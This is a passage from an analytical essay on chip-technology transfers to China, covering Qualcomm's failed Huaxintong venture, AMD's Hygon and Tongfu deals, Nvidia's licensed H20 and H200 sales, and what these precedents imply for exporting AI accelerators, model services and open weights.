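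Weak demand also hurt Huaxintong directly, and it probably contributed to Qualcomm's withdrawal. Intel still held more than 95 percent of the market, and Huaxintong was trying to sell a chip that had already found few buyers as Centriq. But Qualcomm had other reasons to save money, including, according to Tom's Hardware, antitrust fines and the collapse of its plan to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP. So the decision that doomed Huaxintong was made partly for reasons unrelated to servers or to China's ability to build them.

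Amazon announced Graviton, an Arm server chip for its own cloud, in the same month that StarDragon went into production. It withstood the low demand for such chips because it could put Graviton in its own data centres even if nobody else wanted it. Huaxintong's nearest equivalent was the cluster of data centres in Guizhou, but the carriers there were national companies, and the province could not simply order them to buy Huaxintong's chips. No large purchase by the carriers appears to be on record.

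Huaxintong's Arm licence still allowed it to design a successor without Qualcomm. But its small team had never designed a new processor of its own, and its money was running out. By August 2018 the partners had put in RMB 3.8 billion of a planned 4.4 billion, and a new leading-edge design would have needed much of what remained, or more. Randall thought Qualcomm's exit had probably made Guizhou less confident in its investment. Huaxintong had relied on Qualcomm to design its future chips, so when sales were poor it had nothing else to offer customers or investors.

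The Information suggested that the failure might show the dangers of letting bureaucrats pick technology winners. Guizhou's officials did choose badly, but Qualcomm, which knew far more about processors, made the same bet with hundreds of millions of dollars of its own. The province's particular mistake was to make its chip industry depend on a partner that could leave the server market whenever its priorities changed.

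### Where the expertise went

When Huaxintong closed, Qualcomm still owned the processor design. The licence terms are not public, so it is uncertain whether anyone in China kept a right to use it. Huaxintong also had several hundred staff, some of whom had helped bring a large server chip into production. There seems to be no public record of where most of them went, but many of the engineers probably joined other Chinese chip firms, which were hiring heavily at the time.

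Miller names one such firm, Phytium, a designer of Arm-based server processors in Tianjin. His evidence for a link is modest. He writes that Huaxintong and Phytium both belonged to a consortium working on energy-efficient chips, and that at least one chip designer appears to have left Huaxintong for Phytium in 2019. A single engineer can bring valuable knowledge, but it is impossible to say how much Phytium gained without knowing what this one worked on at either company.

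The evidence that Phytium served military research is much stronger. The Washington Post's *China builds advanced weapons systems using American chip technology* (2021) cites former American officials and Western analysts who said that Phytium's chips powered a supercomputer at a secretive military facility in south-western China. The machine simulated the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which could become missiles aimed at an American aircraft carrier or at Taiwan. Phytium presented itself as a commercial company, but its shareholders and main customers were the Chinese state and military, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2021). The United States imposed sanctions on Phytium in 2021.

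None of this shows that Huaxintong helped. The Post's analysts traced the chips to American design software and a Taiwanese factory that used American machinery, and Phytium could have used both if Huaxintong had never existed. Phytium gives its founding year as 2014, two years before the venture began. It presented a 64-core Arm server processor at the Hot Chips engineering conference in August 2015, before Huaxintong was formed. AleksandarK reports in *Phytium Unveils 64-Core Feiteng Tengyun S2500 Processor for Data Centers Despite Sanctions* that a later Phytium chip, the S2500, also has 64 cores of the company's own design. The S2500 uses the same family of Arm instructions as StarDragon, but this is no sign of copying, because most modern phones use it too.

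Former Huaxintong engineers may still have helped Phytium improve a later chip or finish it sooner. That would have harmed the United States if the chip went into weapons research. But Phytium could already design server processors, so the venture cannot have given it that ability. Miller's example therefore supports only a small part of his claim that the server deals harmed the country.

Qualcomm got little from Huaxintong either. Its president had expected the venture to be one of the company's biggest sources of growth within five years. If Qualcomm also hoped to win goodwill in Beijing, the results were mixed. Chinese regulators never approved its purchase of NXP, which it abandoned in July 2018. But its phone business survived, and 46 percent of its revenue came from China in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* reported in 2026 that the company intended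 to sell data-centre chips in China again, including AI accelerators kept below the limits in American export rules.

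## What the deals imply for AI chips and models

Huaxintong and OpenPOWER are almost absent from the debate over AI exports to China, and a brief search found no AI policy text that names either. The debate does include the general argument Miller drew from such deals, that a chip firm can profit from a transfer even when its country loses more than the firm gains. In *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China* (2025), Miller opposed President Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI accelerator (a chip for training and running AI models).

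Senators made similar arguments on 3 December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about export controls and chip smuggling. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk". In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. But he conceded that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics".

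AMD's deals do come up by name. They are a better precedent than IBM's or Qualcomm's because the main Chinese recipients of AMD's technology are still in business.

### AMD's deals with Hygon and Tongfu

In February 2016 AMD set up a joint venture with Chinese partners, including the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, to make server processors based on AMD's new Zen design. AMD was to receive $293 million. It kept 51 percent of the company that held the rights to x86, while its partner, now called Hygon, controlled the company that adapted and sold the chips.

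The first chip, Dhyana, appeared in 2018, the same year as Huaxintong's StarDragon. TechNode's *AMD claims no wrongdoing in passing US chip tech to China* (2019) describes it as almost identical to AMD's EPYC. Like StarDragon, it used Chinese encryption but contained little other Chinese work. But Dhyana ran x86 software, unlike the chips from Huaxintong, PowerCore and Hexin.

TechNode also reported that Pentagon and Commerce Department officials suspected the venture of breaking export controls, which AMD denied. In June 2019 the Commerce Department put Hygon and its related companies on the Entity List. AMD had already decided not to license its next design, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Will Add AMD's China Joint Venture to Entity List*. Hygon therefore lost its partner at about the same time Huaxintong did, and could no longer order chips from GlobalFoundries, the venture's American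 manufacturer.

Hygon, however, kept the Zen design and developed further products. Its revenue was about 6 billion yuan (roughly $850 million) in 2023, and it now also sells AI accelerators. AMD's announced licence covered ordinary processors, so its contribution to the accelerators is uncertain. The licence may have helped mostly indirectly, through the money and experience Hygon gained from selling processors. Even so, Hygon supports Miller's claim of national harm much better than Huaxintong does.

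AMD's other deal concerned packaging, in which a factory mounts finished pieces of silicon and connects them to the rest of a computer. In April 2016 AMD sold 85 percent of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou in China and Penang in Malaysia, to the Chinese firm Tongfu Microelectronics for about $371 million. China's national chip fund supplied roughly three quarters of the money. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, takes the terms of the accompanying licence from a Chinese regulatory filing. The licence lets the plants use AMD's technology permanently and free of charge, for other customers as well as AMD. AMD cannot revoke the licence, which would continue even if AMD sold its remaining stake.

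American officials did not review the sale because packaging looked like routine factory work at the time. Packaging has since become essential to AI accelerators, which combine several pieces of silicon and stacks of memory in one package. In 2025 Washington introduced a list of approved packaging companies that includes no Chinese firms. Wilcox points out that the new rules control shipments but cannot undo AMD's transfer of technology nine years earlier.

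Tongfu's licence is irrevocable, but it covers only the two plants. Advanced chips that pass through an unapproved packager now need an American export licence, so Washington can still restrict some of Tongfu's work. The 2016 technology was a foundation for today's advanced packaging but did not include the most advanced methods. The filing lists Huawei's chip-design arm as an important Tongfu customer, but Wilcox found no public record that Tongfu had used AMD's technology for anyone except AMD.

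AMD also came to depend on its licensee. It bought $1.5 billion of services from the plants in the first nine months of 2025, and Wilcox argues that no other supplier could take on that volume. Sanctions on Tongfu would therefore hurt AMD, which gives an American company a reason to oppose them.

### What each kind of transfer leaves with the buyer

How far AMD's experience applies to AI depends on what the customer receives. A company can sell finished AI chips or license a chip design. It can also offer a model as an online service, or release or license the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

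| Transfer | What the buyer holds | Can the seller withdraw it? | Does it teach the buyer to make a successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | Computing power | Not once delivered, but the seller can stop further supplies | Very little about chip design, though the buyer can use them to train its own models |
| A design licence | The plan of a chip and permission to use it | Only if the contract allows, and the knowledge remains | Yes, if the buyer has capable engineers or the seller trains them |
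| A model as an online service | The model's answers | Yes, at any time | Somewhat, because the buyer can train another model on the answers |
| Model weights | A complete working model | Not in practice | Partly: the buyer can adapt the model but does not receive the training data or methods |

IBM's and Qualcomm's deals were design licences, so they offer little guidance on sales of finished accelerators. A company can take an H200 apart, but the Soviet experience suggests that it would learn too little and too late to compete. The main risk in selling an accelerator is how the buyer uses its computing power, whether or not the buyer ever develops a successor chip. Chinese companies could freely buy Intel's server processors in the 2010s, so they did not need IBM or Qualcomm for computing power. Huaxintong's failure is therefore no evidence that selling accelerators is safe.

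Released weights are closer to AMD's licences. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help and keep using it after relations break down. Weights are in one respect easier to use than a chip design, because they require no manufacturing, only enough accelerators to run the model. Hygon had a permanent right to Zen but still needed a factory to make the chips, which gave the US government some leverage over it in 2019.

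As with chips, how much a recipient can build on a model's weights depends on its own skill. An experienced AI laboratory could study the weights, train the model further and use it to improve its own work. A company without that experience would have a good model that slowly fell behind, much as PowerCore had a good processor but no clear way to make the next one.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200 in China

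Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to license it in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that this arrangement was a one-off product of trade talks with Beijing. In September the Chinese government banned Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products, according to *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) from ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports chip sales to China.

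In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed exports of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The American government's share rose to 25 percent, collected as a tariff on chips that passed through the United States on the way, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy*.

Beijing again obstructed imports. In January 2026 customs officials told import agents that Nvidia's H200 was "not permitted" to enter the country, and the government told technology companies to halt their orders, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Brookings noted that Nvidia had sold them no H200s by mid-May. Although more companies had licences by July, deliveries were still negligible, as Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

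The first H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China began issuing import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Such a rule would let Chinese companies use American computing power abroad while leaving the domestic market to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

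Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. On 17 November, Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping them and did not include them in its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang, who returned as chief executive later that month, was still defending licensed sales in December.

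Washington meanwhile moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. A rule from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the data centre provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the bureau's own performance units, which works out at roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to the bureau's announcement (BIS, 2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the limits on shipments by renting chips in other countries.

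Renting may matter more to Nvidia than its direct sales to China did. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. At the third-quarter rate, licensed sales would have brought in less than $10 billion a year.

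These decisions do not fit one part of Miller's account of the 2010s, in which Washington had no straightforward way to stop a deal. Nvidia needed the government's permission to sell either chip to China, and received it. The government also took a share of the proceeds, which gave it a financial interest in the sales it was supposed to judge. If the H200 decision was a mistake, better export rules alone would not have prevented it.

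### Whether chip sales keep China dependent

Supporters of chip sales argue that a ban helps Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. ITIF says many Chinese buyers would prefer American chips and buy domestic ones because they have no choice. Huang told House committees on 1 December 2026 that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market to grow in, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Supporters also argue that revenue from China pays for American research.

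American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) offers some of the best evidence for this view, though it is about the machines that make chips. Before the American controls of October 2022, Chinese factories avoided inferior domestic tools because they had to compete with the best manufacturers. The controls forced them to try local suppliers, and the article predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will be able to use domestic machines for half of its tools. It rejects the claim that China always aggressively pursued self-reliance, at least for semiconductors.

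That can be true even if, as Miller says, Chinese leaders had made self-reliance a goal by 2014. A government can want domestic suppliers for years while its companies keep buying foreign equipment. American controls probably sped up the change by giving companies the same interest in domestic suppliers as the government. The question for accelerators is whether Chinese companies would still be free to choose Nvidia if Washington allowed the sales.

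Beijing's response to the H20 and H200 suggests they would not. Beijing twice blocked purchases after Washington had approved them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had made a similar objection to the H20 decision in 2025, arguing that a plan to keep China dependent on American technology did not fit Beijing's policy.

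IBM met the same obstacle a decade earlier, when Beijing turned against its servers. Software written for x86 proved a stronger source of dependence, and Nvidia has a comparable advantage in CUDA, the software that many AI developers use to program its chips. That advantage is the best reason to think chip sales could preserve some dependence, but it only helps while Chinese companies are allowed to buy the chips.

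The argument about research funding has the same weakness. Huang said in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion, which would pay for a lot of research. But EconoTimes reports that H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Nvidia also took a charge of $0.4 billion in the first half of its financial year because it could not sell all the H200 products that its licences covered.

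Opponents of selling AI chips to China expect it to use American chips while it builds replacements. Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* quotes the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, who predicts that Chinese companies will train competing models on Nvidia's chips and that when Chinese chips are good enough, "the firms will drop Nvidia". Chris McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says the H200 decision abandoned a policy, in place since 2022, of keeping the largest possible lead over China in AI.

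The events of 2026 support only part of Alperovitch's prediction. He was right that China would keep investing in its own chips whatever Washington sold. He also expected China to take Nvidia's chips while they were available, but it refused them for most of the year. The Emerging Technology Observatory found Chinese commentators divided between buying H200s to speed up AI work now and rejecting them to protect China's long-term autonomy. Beijing eventually compromised by accepting a limited number of chips, kept mostly abroad, which partly served both aims.

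Opponents nevertheless have the stronger case on the H200. Their main concern is the computing power, which each chip supplies whether or not China later becomes self-sufficient. The supporters' case requires Chinese companies to remain dependent for years, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* says Beijing restricts foreign firms' access as Chinese firms become more capable. The choice would be harder if the Chinese government wanted large numbers of American chips for a long time, because the money and the dependence would both be greater, though so would the added computing power.

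### Models as a service and open weights

American AI companies disagree about China partly because they sell different things. Nvidia sells chips, and Huang told the Senate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are "important to America's freedom to innovate" and help researchers examine AI and improve its safety. Open models also give more companies a reason to buy chips. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", according to EconoTimes. A ban on such sales would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Each man's position suits his company, but that does not make his argument wrong.

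In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese groups. IBM and Qualcomm had worked hard to win customers of this kind. Such a ban is effective when a model is offered as an online service, because a customer that loses access has no copy of the model to keep using.

A customer that loses access to a model may still have learned something from it. The customer can collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities without its weights, and the developer cannot undo the transfer by closing the account. It is closer to the movement of engineers from Huaxintong to other firms than to a licence,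 since the original owner never agreed to the transfer and may not be able to measure it.

American rules are now stricter on rented chips than on model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on certain weights as part of a wider AI rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the export classification for weights, as Morrison Foerster explains. The same document imposed the new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies.

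If permanence were the main concern, as it is in Wilcox's account of Tongfu, it would be a mistake to control chips more strictly than open weights. The owner of a data centre can end a rental contract, but nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them. However, a government can count and license chips because they are physical objects, while a control on weights could not stop anyone from using a model that its developer had already published. Washington can still limit the supply of accelerators to a Chinese company that runs an American open model.
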